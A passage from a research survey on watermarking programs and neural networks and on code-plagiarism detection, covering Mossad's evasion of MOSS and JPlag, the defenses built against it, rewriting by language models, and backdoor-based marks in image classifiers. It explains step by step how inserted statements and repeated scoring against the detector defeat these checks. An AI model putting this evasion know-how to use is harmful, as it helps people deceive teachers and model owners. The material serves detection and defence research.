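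They proved that no scheme meets this definition if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist, although nobody has proved it. For schemes whose two algorithms run efficiently, the result needs no assumption, because the existence of such a scheme would imply that one-way functions exist.

The proof constructs a family of programs. An attacker who has any program that computes the same function as a member of the family can efficiently recover that member's original code, which almost certainly carries no mark. An attacker with only query access can't do this, so the third requirement fails. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". The theorem rules out a scheme that protects every program but leaves open whether a mark in an ordinary commercial product can survive.

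A second result concerns a much weaker goal, that every attacker fails at least occasionally on some program. Barak and colleagues showed that even this is impossible if an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. Such a tool rewrites any two equally long programs with the same function so that no efficient test can distinguish the results. If the owner's reader still found the mark after such rewriting, it would distinguish the marked program from an unmarked one of the same length. The argument assumes that the length of a marked program depends only on the length of the original, and that marking changes no output.

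It fails for marks that slightly change what a program does. An obfuscator might even help the owner, who could change the program's output for one randomly chosen input and then use the obfuscator to hide the change. The secret questions and replies that developers plant in language models are marks of this kind.

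## 2020: Mossad and the cost of evading detection

Teachers who use plagiarism detectors rely on the assumption that hiding a copy takes more effort than doing the work oneself. Mike Joy, who created the detector Sherlock with Michael Luck, told Devore-McDonald and Berger in July 2020 that students who can copy a program and get it past Sherlock, JPlag or MOSS "can program to a good standard already." If he is right, a successful disguise does little harm, because the student has already learned what the course teaches. Another version of the assumption is that students, who copy to save work, won't spend longer hiding a copy than the assignment would take them.

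Joy's claim holds up well for students who have no tool built for the purpose. In *Criminal Minds*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) gave first-term students in Karlsruhe and Stockholm a working Java program of about 350 lines for the game Dots and Boxes, and asked them to make it unrecognizable without breaking it. The researchers used JPlag to compare each of the 35 altered programs with its original. Independent solutions to the task were at most 26 percent similar to one another. Three copies fell below that figure, and only one of the 35 was both dissimilar and correct. Everyone who got below 50 percent had worked for at least an hour. The volunteers were stronger than the average student in their courses, and many used chatbots, so a typical student working alone might do worse.

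A beginner would probably still need more than an hour to write 350 lines, so the experiment supports the claim about skill better than the claim about time. Mossad, the program that Devore-McDonald and Berger presented in 2020, undermines both claims because it takes only a few minutes and requires no understanding of the copied code.

### One harmless line

MOSS hashes every run of *k* consecutive tokens and keeps the smallest hash in each window as part of the program's fingerprint. Inserting even one token into shared code changes every run that spans the insertion point, which can affect up to *k* − 1 hashes. Devore-McDonald and Berger call this hash disruption.

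The two-line program from the explanation of winnowing shows it on a small scale. The lines `int hello = 0;` and `return hello;` had the hash values 30, 15, 56, 83, 71 and 10, and their fingerprint was 15, 56 and 10. Suppose a copier puts `bool nothing = true;` between them. The program never uses the new variable, so it still returns the same result. It now has 13 tokens and 11 groups of three, with the hash values 30, 15, 56, 12, 45, 39, 97, 62, 80, 71 and 10. (Devore-McDonald and Berger print the last value as 9, but it must still be 10 because the last three tokens have not changed.) Winnowing then selects as follows.

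| Window | Smallest value | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 15, 56 | 15 | recorded |
| 15, 56, 12 | 12 | recorded |
| 56, 12, 45 | 12 | already recorded |
| 12, 45, 39 | 12 | already recorded |
| 45, 39, 97 | 39 | recorded |
| 39, 97, 62 | 39 | already recorded |
| 97, 62, 80 | 62 | recorded |
| 62, 80, 71 | 62 | already recorded |
| 80, 71, 10 | 10 | recorded |

The new program fingerprint is 15, 12, 39, 62 and 10. The hash 83 no longer occurs in the program because it stood for a number, a semicolon and `return`, and the new line now separates the semicolon from `return`. The insertion also split the three tokens that hash to 71, but the new line ends with a semicolon too, so the same sequence still occurs. The three tokens that hash to 56 are untouched, but 56 is no longer in the fingerprint because its new neighbor 12 is smaller, and MOSS selects 12 in the windows where it might have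 chosen 56. Five of the six original hashes are still in the program, but only two of the three that MOSS had recorded are still in the fingerprint.

In longer programs, a few insertions can remove a long match entirely. Suppose *k* is 20 and two programs share a run of 60 tokens, which contains 41 groups of 20. One statement inserted in the middle leaves two runs of 30 tokens with 11 groups each, so 22 of the 41 groups survive. Three evenly spaced statements leave four runs of 15 tokens, which are too short to contain a group, so the whole match disappears.

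This is consistent with winnowing's guarantee, which covers only shared runs of *t* or more tokens, because a copier gets past MOSS by leaving no run that long. Schleimer and colleagues reported in 2003 that they had traced every missed match they knew of to a bug or a user's misunderstanding. They were unlikely to hear about successful disguises, because a teacher who sees a low score has no reason to complain. JPlag has the same weakness because it ignores matches below a minimum length.

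### Fifteen disguised programs

Mossad inserts randomly chosen lines at random positions in a copied C or C++ program. The lines come from the program itself and from a small stock of common statements. Mossad keeps an addition only if the compiler, which removes code that has no effect, produces the same machine instructions as before, so the copy still behaves like the original. Mossad then submits the result to MOSS and keeps adding lines until the score reaches a target set by the user. In one example from the paper, two added lines in a short function were enough for MOSS to report no match.

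Devore-McDonald and Berger tested Mossad on 390 student solutions, each 11 to 116 lines long, to three assignments in C: sorting a list of strings, converting a color image to gray, and computing a binomial coefficient recursively. They picked five solutions from each assignment, disguised them with Mossad using a target score of 25 percent, and ran MOSS on the whole class. The disguised programs scored 15.4 percent on average, and none scored above 24. The 250 most similar pairs of student programs, which are all that MOSS lists for a large class, averaged 26.2 percent. Teachers they surveyed said they became suspicious at about 30 percent on average.

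Mossad stops only when it reaches its target, so the scores below 25 percent are partly built into the method. The more informative result is that it reached the target consistently and quickly. The figure for ordinary student pairs may also be too high, since some of those students had probably copied from each other. Some pairs scored up to 98 percent, and when Devore-McDonald and Berger read five pairs that JPlag had scored at 100 percent, about half looked suspicious to them. This makes little difference to a teacher who reads a ranked list from the top, because the clumsy copies come first and the disguised ones come far below.

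The researchers then tried three other detectors. For JPlag, they ran Mossad again using JPlag's scores. For Sherlock and for Fett, a 2019 tool that compares the grammatical structure of programs, they reused copies that Mossad had made using MOSS's scores. The table gives similarity scores in percent.

| Detector | Disguised copies, average | Disguised copies, highest | Student programs, average |
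|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 15.4 | 24 | 26.2 (250 most similar pairs) |
| JPlag | 1.1 | 38 | 28.2 |
| Sherlock | 6.2 | 61 | 24.1 |
| Fett | 5.9 | 37.6 | 45 |

JPlag's average of 1.1 percent exaggerates the effect of the disguise because it seems to cover every pair that contains a disguised program, and most of these compare it with an unrelated classmate's work. The highest scores are a better guide to the risk of getting caught. JPlag gave one disguised copy 38 percent, above the researchers' cutoff, but its 250 most similar student pairs averaged 76.9 percent, so a teacher would probably have stopped reading long before reaching the copy. The results for Sherlock and Fett suggest that a copier need not know which detector the teacher uses, though the 61 percent from Sherlock shows that the disguise doesn't always work.

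In 95 percent of the runs, Mossad finished within about 4 minutes for the sorting task, 5.5 for the image task and 7.5 for the recursion task. The running time depends mainly on how quickly the MOSS server responds. Mossad reached the target at every program length in these assignments when it used the stock of common statements, but it failed without them on programs of 35 lines or fewer, which contain few lines that it can safely repeat.

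### Thirty copies of one program

Older obfuscators always turn the same input into the same output. If two students run a shared solution through such a tool, they hand in identical files. Mossad is randomized, so its copies differ from one another as well as from the source.

Devore-McDonald and Berger made 30 versions of each of five programs and had MOSS compare the versions of each program. Thirty versions form 435 pairs, and the 250 most similar pairs had an average score of 12.1 percent, with a high of 27 percent. A large group of students could therefore hand in versions of the same solution, and the scores would give the teacher little reason to suspect any of them.

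A low score does not help a copier whose program looks strange, as the output of older obfuscators did. Devore-McDonald and Berger asked 30 doctoral students in a course for future teaching assistants to grade ten programs each in 20 minutes. The programs were a mix of real student work, Mossad's copies and an obfuscator's output.

Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two average grades in units of the grades' standard deviation. Between real programs and Mossad's copies, it was 0.15 for program design and 0.11 for readability, both small. For the obfuscated programs, it was 1.7 and 1.1. No grader reported anything unusual about Mossad's copies.

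The 30 graders all came from one university, had about two minutes to grade each program, and were not asked to look for copying. Devore-McDonald and Berger acknowledge that more time or different instructions might have changed the result. Mossad only adds lines, so the copy keeps everything in the original in the same order, and a reader who saw the two programs side by side might well notice the copying. But a class of 135 has 9,045 pairs of programs, so a reader would need some reason to compare those two.

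For many teachers, that reason is a high MOSS score. The researchers ran two surveys on social media, and the answers conflicted. In a quick poll of 128 people, 65 percent said they read almost none of their students' programs. In a longer survey of 50 faculty members, 65 percent said they read nearly all of them. Neither sample is reliable enough to show how common careful reading is. But among respondents to the longer survey who read few programs, 85 percent looked only at those with high MOSS scores.

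Aiken states on the MOSS web page, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, that relying only on the scores is a misuse of the service and that a person must look at the code before accusing anyone. This rule protects innocent students who get high scores, but it does not help detect a disguised copy whose score is so low that nobody opens the file.

### What an attacker can learn from the detector

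Aiken has published the winnowing algorithm but not the source code of MOSS or its value of *k*, the number of tokens below which it cannot detect a match. Without that value, a copier doesn't know how much to change to avoid detection. Devore-McDonald and Berger estimated *k* through ordinary use of the service. They moved blocks of lines around inside functions in 30 student programs and noted how large a block had to be before MOSS recognized it in its new place. That size is a rough value of *k* in lines of code. The results of tests with added statements were consistent with this estimate.

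Aiken could change the setting, but anyone could measure it again. MOSS also uses the same setting for every class, although it may vary with the programming language, so one person's measurement helps every copier. The owner of a language model can do better by randomly choosing different secret questions for each model.

Mossad itself doesn't need to know *k*, because it uses the score from each MOSS check to decide whether to continue. Collberg and colleagues had warned in 2004 that a student could check a disguised copy with MOSS before handing it in, and Mossad automates this check. To find out how much the score contributed, Devore-McDonald and Berger built two simpler versions that use the estimate of *k* instead of running MOSS. One always adds the same kind of statement in the same way, and its copies averaged 16.7 percent. The other makes some random choices, and its copies averaged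 19.6 percent. Both figures are close to the full version's 15.4 percent.

A copier who has either the score or the hidden parameter can therefore hide a single copy. Withholding only one of them would not have protected MOSS. The score made more difference when many students copied the same program. Versions of one program made by the partly random tool averaged 24.2 percent similarity to one another, with a maximum of 46 percent. For some source programs, about 80 percent of the listed pairs were above the 25 percent cutoff. The tool that makes no random choices produces identical copies, which score 100 percent.

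Both routes depend on access to the detector. Aiken once restricted MOSS to instructors and course staff, but now anyone can get an account by asking. In November 2022 he began enforcing a limit of 100 submissions per user per day, because robots were submitting tens of thousands of jobs daily. The limit reduces server load and slows automated searches, but each submission still returns a score. A copier can also avoid the limit by using JPlag, which is open source and runs on the user's own computer. A model thief can test changes privately in the same way.

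### Letting the compiler clean up

Devore-McDonald and Berger told the makers of MOSS, Sherlock and JPlag about the attack more than 120 days before they published. Aiken and Joy discussed it with them, but the makers of JPlag did not reply. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three detectors had changed substantially by the time the paper appeared. Devore-McDonald and Berger did not release Mossad publicly but offered it to other researchers on request.

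They also proposed a partial countermeasure based on Mossad's own safety check, which requires every added line to disappear when the compiler optimizes the program. A teacher can compile all the submissions with optimization and give MOSS the resulting assembly code, a readable form of the machine instructions, instead of the source code. This removed the effect of the disguise in all three assignments. The compiler normalizes the programs, as in Ko and colleagues' comparison of compiled programs.

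The method is awkward in practice because MOSS highlights matches in the assembly code, and the teacher has to trace them back to the students' programs by hand. Compilers also put standard instructions at the beginning and end of every function, which produces matches between innocent students. Devore-McDonald and Berger did not say how many, so the method's false positive rate is unknown. The method also requires a suitable compiler, and they doubted that compiling languages such as Python and JavaScript would give clean enough output.

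Comparing compiled programs would probably fail against an adaptive attack. It works on Mossad because Mossad accepts only additions that the compiler deletes, but the researchers noted that a more sophisticated equivalence test would allow a wider range of changes. Two programs can do the same thing with different machine instructions, so a successor to Mossad could make changes that remain after compilation.

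Devore-McDonald and Berger also tried SourcererCC, which finds duplicated code in large software collections. It reported many near copies but included almost every program in the class, so its warnings were useless. They suggested that extra branches and loops could defeat the dependence graphs of GPLAG, but they had no copy to test, and its makers had designed it to tolerate added code. They thought that code review, or requiring students to submit their edit history, might make copying harder to hide, and left both ideas for later study. In 2024 *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* made the detector itself remove useless statements, which raised the scores of disguised copies from between 10 and 30 percent to at least 95 percent.

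## 2022 to 2026: undoing disguise, and rewriting by language models

Comparing compiled programs undid Mossad's disguise, but teachers then had to look for copied passages in machine instructions. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where JPlag is developed, tried to build a defense into the detector so that teachers could keep reading the students' source code.

The first attempt was a bachelor's thesis, Krieg's *Preventing Code Insertion Attacks on Token-Based Software Plagiarism Detectors* (2022), which changed JPlag in three ways. Two changes remove unused variables and some unreachable code, and they need separate work for each programming language. The third tries to recognize inserted tokens and filter them out in any language. Mossad could no longer produce usable copies against the modified JPlag. But Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, in *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks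 on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, later judged the token filter slow and only partly effective.

### Removing dead statements and restoring the order

Token sequence normalization, the method of *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, adds a step between reading the programs and comparing them. JPlag treats each program as follows:

1. For every statement, it records which variables the statement reads and which it changes. It marks a statement as critical if it does more than set a variable, for example if it prints a line or starts a loop.
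2. It builds a graph with one node per statement. A flow edge runs from a statement that sets a variable to a statement that reads it. Other edges record which statements must keep their order for the program to work.
3. It deletes the dead statements, which are those from which no path of flow edges leads to a critical statement.
4. It writes out the tokens of the remaining statements by their distance from the start of the graph. If several statements are equally far away, it sorts them by type of token.

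The paper's example is a short program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The disguised copy has one new line, `boolean debug = false;`, and two lines in the loop are swapped.

| Original statement | Original token | Disguised copy | Dead statement removed | Order restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int i = 1;` | variable | variable | variable | variable |
| | | variable | | |
| `while (i <= 10) {` | loop start | loop start | loop start | loop start |
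| `int square = i * i;` | variable | variable | variable | variable |
| `println(square);` | method call | assignment | assignment | method call |
| `i++;` | assignment | method call | method call | assignment |
| `}` | loop end | loop end | loop end | loop end |

No statement reads `debug`, so no flow edge leaves its line and the method deletes that line. The line `i++` survives because the loop condition reads `i` in the next iteration. Both `i++` and the print statement must come after the square is calculated, but neither depends on the other. They are equally far from the start, so the sorting puts them in the same order however the copier arranged them.

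GPLAG was slow because it compared dependence graphs directly. The Karlsruhe method builds one graph per program and then compares tokens as before. This raised the running time from 7.0 to 7.9 seconds for 626 tic-tac-toe programs, and from 16.8 to 23.3 seconds for 434 much longer board game programs.

JPlag discards the graph afterwards and shows teachers the programs as the students submitted them. The researchers wanted this because traces of a disguise, such as an unused variable, can be evidence in a misconduct case.

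### Joining broken matches

Normalization undoes only the disguises its designers anticipated. Subsequence match merging, the method of Sağlam and colleagues, instead relies on the fact that every successful disguise must break the shared runs of tokens into pieces too short to count. These pieces usually still lie close together and in the same order in both programs.

Merging therefore starts after JPlag has compared two programs, and it also uses the matches that were too short to count. Two matches are neighbors if one follows the other in both programs with no third match in between. The method joins neighbors if each is at least two tokens long and the gap between them averages no more than six tokens across the two programs, and it then ignores the tokens in the gap. It repeats this until there is nothing more to join, then discards any match still below the minimum length.

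Suppose a program has 24 tokens, and a copier adds a two-token statement such as `int spare = 0;` after the eighth token and another after the sixteenth. The copy has 28 tokens and shares three runs of eight with the original. JPlag's minimum match length is nine tokens, so the similarity is zero. Joining the first two runs gives a match of 16 tokens and removes two tokens from the copy's length, so the similarity is 2 × 16 / (24 + 26), or 64 percent. Joining the third run as well raises it to 100 percent.

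The method needs no knowledge of the programming language or the disguise. In one test, Sağlam and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the tokens in each copied program. Merging raised the median similarity to the original by 30 to 44 points, depending on the assignment.

Unrelated programs also contain short matches that lie close together by chance, so loose settings would raise the scores of innocent students. The researchers tried every minimum length from one token up to JPlag's minimum, and every maximum gap from 1 to 20 tokens, before choosing a minimum length of two and a maximum gap of six. If they chose these settings on the same student programs used in the evaluation, the published results will somewhat overstate how well the method works.

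### Four million comparisons

Sağlam and Schmid tested the two defenses, separately and together, in more than four million comparisons of programs from six university assignments. They generated the disguised copies automatically. The table shows the median similarity, in percent, for copies disguised by inserting statements that do nothing. The column for unrelated programs shows JPlag's scores without any defense.

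| Assignment | Unrelated programs | Copies, no defense | Normalization | Merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, Java | 5.1 | 10.6 | 100.0 | 35.1 | 100.0 |
| Spanning tree, Java | 0.0 | 19.6 | 99.7 | 58.1 | 99.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe, Java | 6.1 | 5.3 | 99.5 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| Board game, Java | 16.2 | 18.7 | 97.2 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Student records, C++ | 9.9 | 19.5 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 74.1 |
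| Fourier series, C++ | 12.0 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 40.9 | 74.6 |

Without a defense, the disguised tic-tac-toe programs were less similar to their originals than unrelated programs were to each other. Normalization almost completely reversed the disguise in Java. It increased the distance between copies and unrelated programs the most on tic-tac-toe, by about 94 percentage points. The paper's summary reports an increase of up to 99.65 points, but this figure is the distance after normalization on the spanning tree assignment. The distance there was 19.59 points before normalization, so it increased by about 80 points.

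The C++ results are much weaker, and the experiment cannot show why. The Java copies came from a tool that inserts statements wherever it can, while Mossad made the C++ copies and stopped as soon as they scored below 25 percent. Developers also have to program the first step of normalization separately for each language, and the C++ version may recognize fewer dead statements. Combining normalization with merging helped a great deal for C++, probably because merging closes many of the gaps that remain after normalization.

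The defenses also change the scores of innocent pairs. Normalization changed the median similarity of unrelated programs by between −1.2 and +0.3 points. With both defenses, the median rose by 0.9 to 6.75 points, with the largest increase for the short spanning tree programs. Sağlam and Schmid consider this negligible. They measured the effect with Cliff's delta, the probability that a score with the defenses is higher than one without them, minus the probability that it is lower. The highest value was 0.19, where 0 means no difference and 1 means every score with the defenses is higher. But a teacher reads only the top of the list, and a small shift in the median does not show whether a few innocent pairs rose a lot.

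Mossad made these copies by checking its progress against JPlag without defenses. Sağlam and Schmid also had it check against JPlag with both defenses, on ten programs from each C++ assignment. The median time to reach 25 percent similarity rose from 24 to 110 minutes for one assignment and from 48 to 190 minutes for the other, and the slowest run took more than six hours. The median copy grew to more than four times the length of its original, compared with about twice without the defenses.

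Sağlam and Schmid conclude that disguising a program this way is now more tedious than doing the assignment. The running time alone does not support this, since a student can leave a computer running overnight. The added length is better protection, because a program four times as long as the original stands out. But Mossad still got its copies below 25 percent. It also kept inserting statements as before, and a tool designed to beat these defenses could make other kinds of changes.

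### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Researchers often test a detector by picking a similarity threshold and counting the copies that score above it as caught. Sağlam and Schmid call this practice fundamentally flawed. Similarity scores differ so much between assignments that researchers can only set a sensible threshold after seeing the results, which lets them choose one that favors their own tool. Ko and colleagues, for example, chose the best threshold for each detector from the same data they used to compare the detectors.

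The number of copies caught also doesn't show how clearly a detector separates copies from other programs. With a cutoff of 50 percent, a detector that scores every copy at 51 percent catches as many as one that scores every copy at 95 percent. A teacher would find the second far more useful, particularly on an assignment where independent solutions sometimes reach 50 percent.

Sağlam and Schmid instead measure the distance between the median similarity of copies and that of unrelated pairs. As a stricter measure, they also take the distance from the lower quartile of the copies to the upper quartile of the unrelated pairs. If this is above zero, at least three quarters of the copies score higher than at least three quarters of the unrelated pairs. For tic-tac-toe programs that GPT-4 had rewritten, merging put the medians 31 points apart but the quartiles only 5, so many copies were still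 hard to distinguish from innocent work.

These measures don't show how many innocent pairs a teacher will have to read before reaching a copy. The point where the teacher stops reading becomes a threshold in practice. The AUROC, which also avoids choosing a cutoff, has the same problem when almost all pairs are innocent, because many of them can rank ahead of the copies even when the area is close to 1. Reporting how far down the list the copies appear would be more informative, and Sağlam and Schmid do this for programs generated by GPT-4.

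### Undoing refactoring

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by storing an intermediate result in a new variable. In Sağlam and Schmid's four Java assignments, an automatic refactoring tool reduced the median similarity of copies to between 14 and 35 percent. Normalization did not help, because the copies contained no dead or moved statements. Merging raised the medians to between 25 and 43 percent and roughly doubled the gap between them and the scores of unrelated programs on most assignments, but the scores of copies and unrelated programs still overlapped somewhat.

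*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense called Nocte, which rewrites every program into a standard structure before JPlag compares them. Nocte first turns each program into a code property graph, which combines the program's grammatical structure with the order in which its parts run and the dependencies between them. It then searches the graph for 14 patterns and replaces each with a standard form. For example, it replaces `for` loops with `while` loops, and it replaces a variable that is used only once with its value. If an `if` statement tests whether something is not true, Nocte removes the "not" and swaps the two branches.

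One replacement can make another possible, so Nocte repeats each search until the pattern no longer occurs. It checks that a replacement preserves the program's behavior. For example, it moves a value only if nothing can change that value in the meantime. Nocte also removes dead statements and sorts independent ones. Finally, it converts the graph back into a sequence of tokens, which JPlag compares in the usual way.

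On refactored copies, Nocte put the median copy 76 to 92 points above the median unrelated pair, compared with 23 to 39 points for merging. But the refactoring tool used only changes that Nocte is designed to reverse. Maisch and colleagues point out that they built the tool and the defense separately, with different technology, and applied the changes many times and in combination. The result shows that Nocte works as intended, but like GPLAG's success in 2006, it is little evidence of how the defense would handle a copier who makes changes it isn't designed to reverse.

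The list can grow, but only to cover disguises that somebody has already noticed. Nocte also needs separate patterns for each programming language, and so far has them for Java. It raised the scores of unrelated programs more than the other defenses did, with a Cliff's delta of 0.23 for tic-tac-toe and 0.24 for the board game, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 for merging. Analyzing the board games took a little over nine minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough for a check that a teacher runs a few times per semester.

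### Rewriting by language models

A language model can rewrite a copied program in one step, without a list of permitted changes. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rewrite five programs from each of five assignments, using 15 differently worded requests. The table gives the rewrites' median similarities to the originals in percent.

| Assignment | GPT-4 rewrites, no defense | Normalization | Merging |
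|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, Java | 55 | 55 | 74 |
| Spanning tree, Java | 67 | 69 | 84 |
| Tic-tac-toe, Java | 28 | 28 | 39 |
| Student records, C++ | 20 | 15 | 23 |
| Fourier series, C++ | 41 | 36 | 51 |

Rewriting programs with GPT-4 disguised them less reliably than inserting statements did. On the two shortest Java assignments, most of the rewrites remained easy to recognize, while on the C++ student records, many scored no higher for similarity than unrelated programs. Results also varied widely between requests. The rewrites were not guaranteed to work, and for three programs of more than 300 lines, more than 50 attempts did not produce a valid version.

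Normalization made little difference, because GPT-4 changed far more than the order of statements. Merging raised all the medians, but on the C++ student records it widened the gap between copies and unrelated programs by less than half a point. Nocte had no notable effect on GPT-4's rewrites in tests by Maisch and colleagues. They found that GPT-4 had changed loops in ways Nocte did not cover, replaced whole algorithms, and used library functions in place of the original code. New patterns could cover the loops, but Maisch and colleagues regard replaced algorithms as outside what Nocte can do.

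Many of the volunteers in the Dots and Boxes experiment used chatbots too, and only one produced a well-disguised copy that worked. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so its failures on longer programs are a poor guide to what students can do now.

Fedorov, Monden and Tamada (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, tested a much older method on newer language models. They had the models paraphrase Java files from open-source projects and compared the results using *k*-gram birthmarks like those of Myles and Collberg. The birthmarks remained effective, though models specialized for programming hid the copies better, and copies by OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to detect. The test did not include student assignments, so it is unclear whether birthmarks would work on them.

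A language model that rewrites more and more of a program eventually produces a new one. Sağlam and Schmid warn against detectors that try to match even that program to the original. All correct solutions to an assignment do the same thing, so a detector that matched programs by their behavior would flag students who had worked independently. Sağlam and Schmid argue that teachers first have to decide what counts as plagiarism.

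### Programs with no original

A student can also give a language model the assignment text and hand in what it writes. A detector that looks for copies then has no classmate's program to match. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Biderman and Raff published the first well-known demonstration of this against MOSS. According to Sağlam and Schmid, Biderman and Raff showed that language models such as GPT-J, which anyone can download, produce correct and varied solutions that get past MOSS with minimal human input.

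Similarity can still reveal generated programs if several students use the same model. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 write 50 solutions to each of three Java assignments. The median similarity between two of its programs was 20 percent for the social network assignment, 33 percent for the spanning tree and 21 percent for tic-tac-toe, compared with 5, 0 and 6 percent between two students' programs. Merging increased the similarity between GPT-4's programs by 8 to 11 percentage points.

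For tic-tac-toe, mixing 50 programs by GPT-4 with those of 615 students gave 220,780 pairs. With both defenses switched on, the 158 most similar pairs included 90 percent of the generated programs, and the top 711 included all of them. Reading 158 pairs is realistic for a large course.

The test assumes that 50 people used the same model and submitted its output unchanged. If only one student does so, the class contains no other generated program to match it. Maisch and colleagues suggest that teachers add some generated programs to the collection before running the detector. This helps only if the teacher's model and the student's write similar code. A similarity of 20 or 30 percent is also weak evidence against an individual, since independent solutions to a large assignment are often almost as similar.

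GPT-4 was also a weak programmer by current standards. When given a tic-tac-toe assignment, for which students wrote 236 lines on average, it often produced programs that printed extra output or behaved slightly differently from what the task required, and it sometimes left comments where code should have been. Sağlam and Schmid concluded that generation worked only for small assignments. That limit no longer applies to most coursework, because current models often complete software tasks that would take a professional a day or more.

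Other tools try to recognize machine-written code without comparing it to other programs. Sağlam and Schmid reviewed several tests of these detectors and did not consider them reliable enough for use. In one, Orenstrakh and colleagues tried eight detectors of AI-generated content on 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT and 40 written by ChatGPT, and found them much less accurate on code than on ordinary text. In another, Pan and colleagues used 5,069 Python programs written by people, along with ChatGPT's solutions to the same problems, and concluded that five detectors could not reliably tell the two apart. A false alarm is also hard for a student to answer, because there is no second program for a teacher to compare with the student's.

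Some students now generate code with AI instead of copying it from other people. Sağlam and Schmid report that in an introductory course studied by Chen and colleagues in 2024, suspected plagiarism increased and shifted from traditional sources to AI tools. The 66 programming students surveyed by Oscar Karnalim regarded help from an AI as morally comparable to help from a classmate.

### Checking the student instead of the program

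Some courses now ask students to use the tools that make detection so difficult. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on an assignment in which 18 pairs of students built applications with coding agents, programs that write and change code largely by themselves. The students were meant to stay in control by working from written specifications of what the software should do. But the agents wrote 69 percent of those specifications, sometimes from a request of a few words.

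This was a single assignment, but its result undermines the idea that a teacher can grade students' plans and leave the code to AI. Pinto and colleagues recommend assessing what students specify, review and can explain. They also recommend using software to enforce the steps of the process instead of trusting students or agents to follow them.

Other proposals also focus on the person who submitted a program rather than on the finished program. *Use of AI Tools* (2026), a set of guidelines for computing colleges, recommends that students write code live, explain it aloud or modify it in stages, and that they keep their work under version control, which records successive changes. Some courses go further and track how students write their programs. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) examines how students in an introductory course perceived and understood one such tool, and its title suggests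 that some of them were unclear about its purpose.

Oral examination is the oldest of these checks, and universities already use it for suspect submissions, but examining every student takes a lot of staff time. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a system in which three language-model agents examine each student on the code they submitted. Its developers used it in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, in Hebrew and English. They argue that a working program is no longer clear evidence that the student who submitted it could have written it.

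That argument removes the need to establish where the code came from. A student who can explain a copied program passes, as Mike Joy's defense of plagiarism detectors would have allowed, and a student who cannot explain it fails even if no detector finds a source. The owner of a neural network still has to establish where a suspected copy came from, because a copied model works as well for the copier as for the owner.

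## 2017 to 2023: the first marks in neural networks and their removal

The first neural networks that researchers tried to mark were image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Most of the experiments used two public collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes). The networks were small by present standards, but the methods now used on language models descend from three ideas of this period.

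### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues made the first attempt to watermark a neural network in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They wrote a 256-bit message into one layer of an image classifier. The layer has 64 filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect a pattern. Each filter acts as one neuron and has nine weights for each of the 64 neurons in the previous layer, 576 in all.

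To read the message, the owner needs weight access and a secret key, a table of random numbers with one row of 576 numbers for each bit. The owner then does the following:

1. Average the 64 filters into a single list of 576 numbers, so that the order of the filters doesn't matter.
2. Multiply each number in the list by the number in the same place in the key's first row, and add up the products.
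3. Read a 1 if the sum is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative, then repeat with the other rows.

Suppose the list had only three numbers, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the row of the key were 1, 2 and −1. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives −0.4, so the bit is 0. To make the bit 1, the owner has to change the weights, for example to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, which give 0.2.

Uchida and colleagues embedded the message during training by adding a penalty that is large when one of the sums that encode it has the wrong sign. A network can usually work about equally well with many different weights, and the penalty steers training towards weights that carry the message. The marked network misclassified 7.97 percent of the test images, compared with 8.04 percent for an unmarked one. Writing the message into a finished network without retraining it for its task raised the error to 10.57 percent.

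In an unrelated network, each bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so all 256 would match with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>. This probability holds only if the owner fixed the key before seeing the suspect model, because anyone who chooses the key afterwards can find one that extracts any message from any network.

Uchida and colleagues tested the watermark against fine-tuning and pruning, which honest users also do. Every bit was still correct after fine-tuning, whether on the same kind of images or a different kind. The message survived pruning 65 percent of the layer's weights, and pruning 80 percent damaged only 2 of the 256 bits. Embedding a second watermark in this layer flipped 30.9 percent of the first watermark's bits, but in a layer with four times as many averaged weights it flipped only 0.4 percent. They also warned that a copier might change the network's structure without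 changing its function, and left that for later study.

### Secret pictures with wrong answers

The owner of a stolen network can often only query it, so Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, marked networks with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on particular inputs. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label and trained the network on these along with the ordinary images. The marked networks gave all 100 assigned labels and classified ordinary images about as well as before. Unmarked networks gave 7 of the assigned labels when there were 10 classes and none on ImageNet.

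A thief could still look for pictures on which a stolen network happens to give odd answers and present them as a secret key. Adi and colleagues prevent this by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment before any dispute. The commitment hides the pictures and their labels, and the owner cannot change them later. The key works only once, however, because a thief who learns the pictures when the owner reveals them to an examiner can retrain the network on them. The researchers sketched a protocol that would convince the examiner without revealing the pictures, but left a practical version as an open problem.

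They also proved that nobody can remove the watermark quickly if the backdoor is "strong", meaning that anyone who can remove it could, in the same time, turn any network into an accurate one. Plagiarism detectors rely on the same assumption about effort, which here is the stated premise of a theorem. Whether real networks have strong backdoors has to be tested by experiment.

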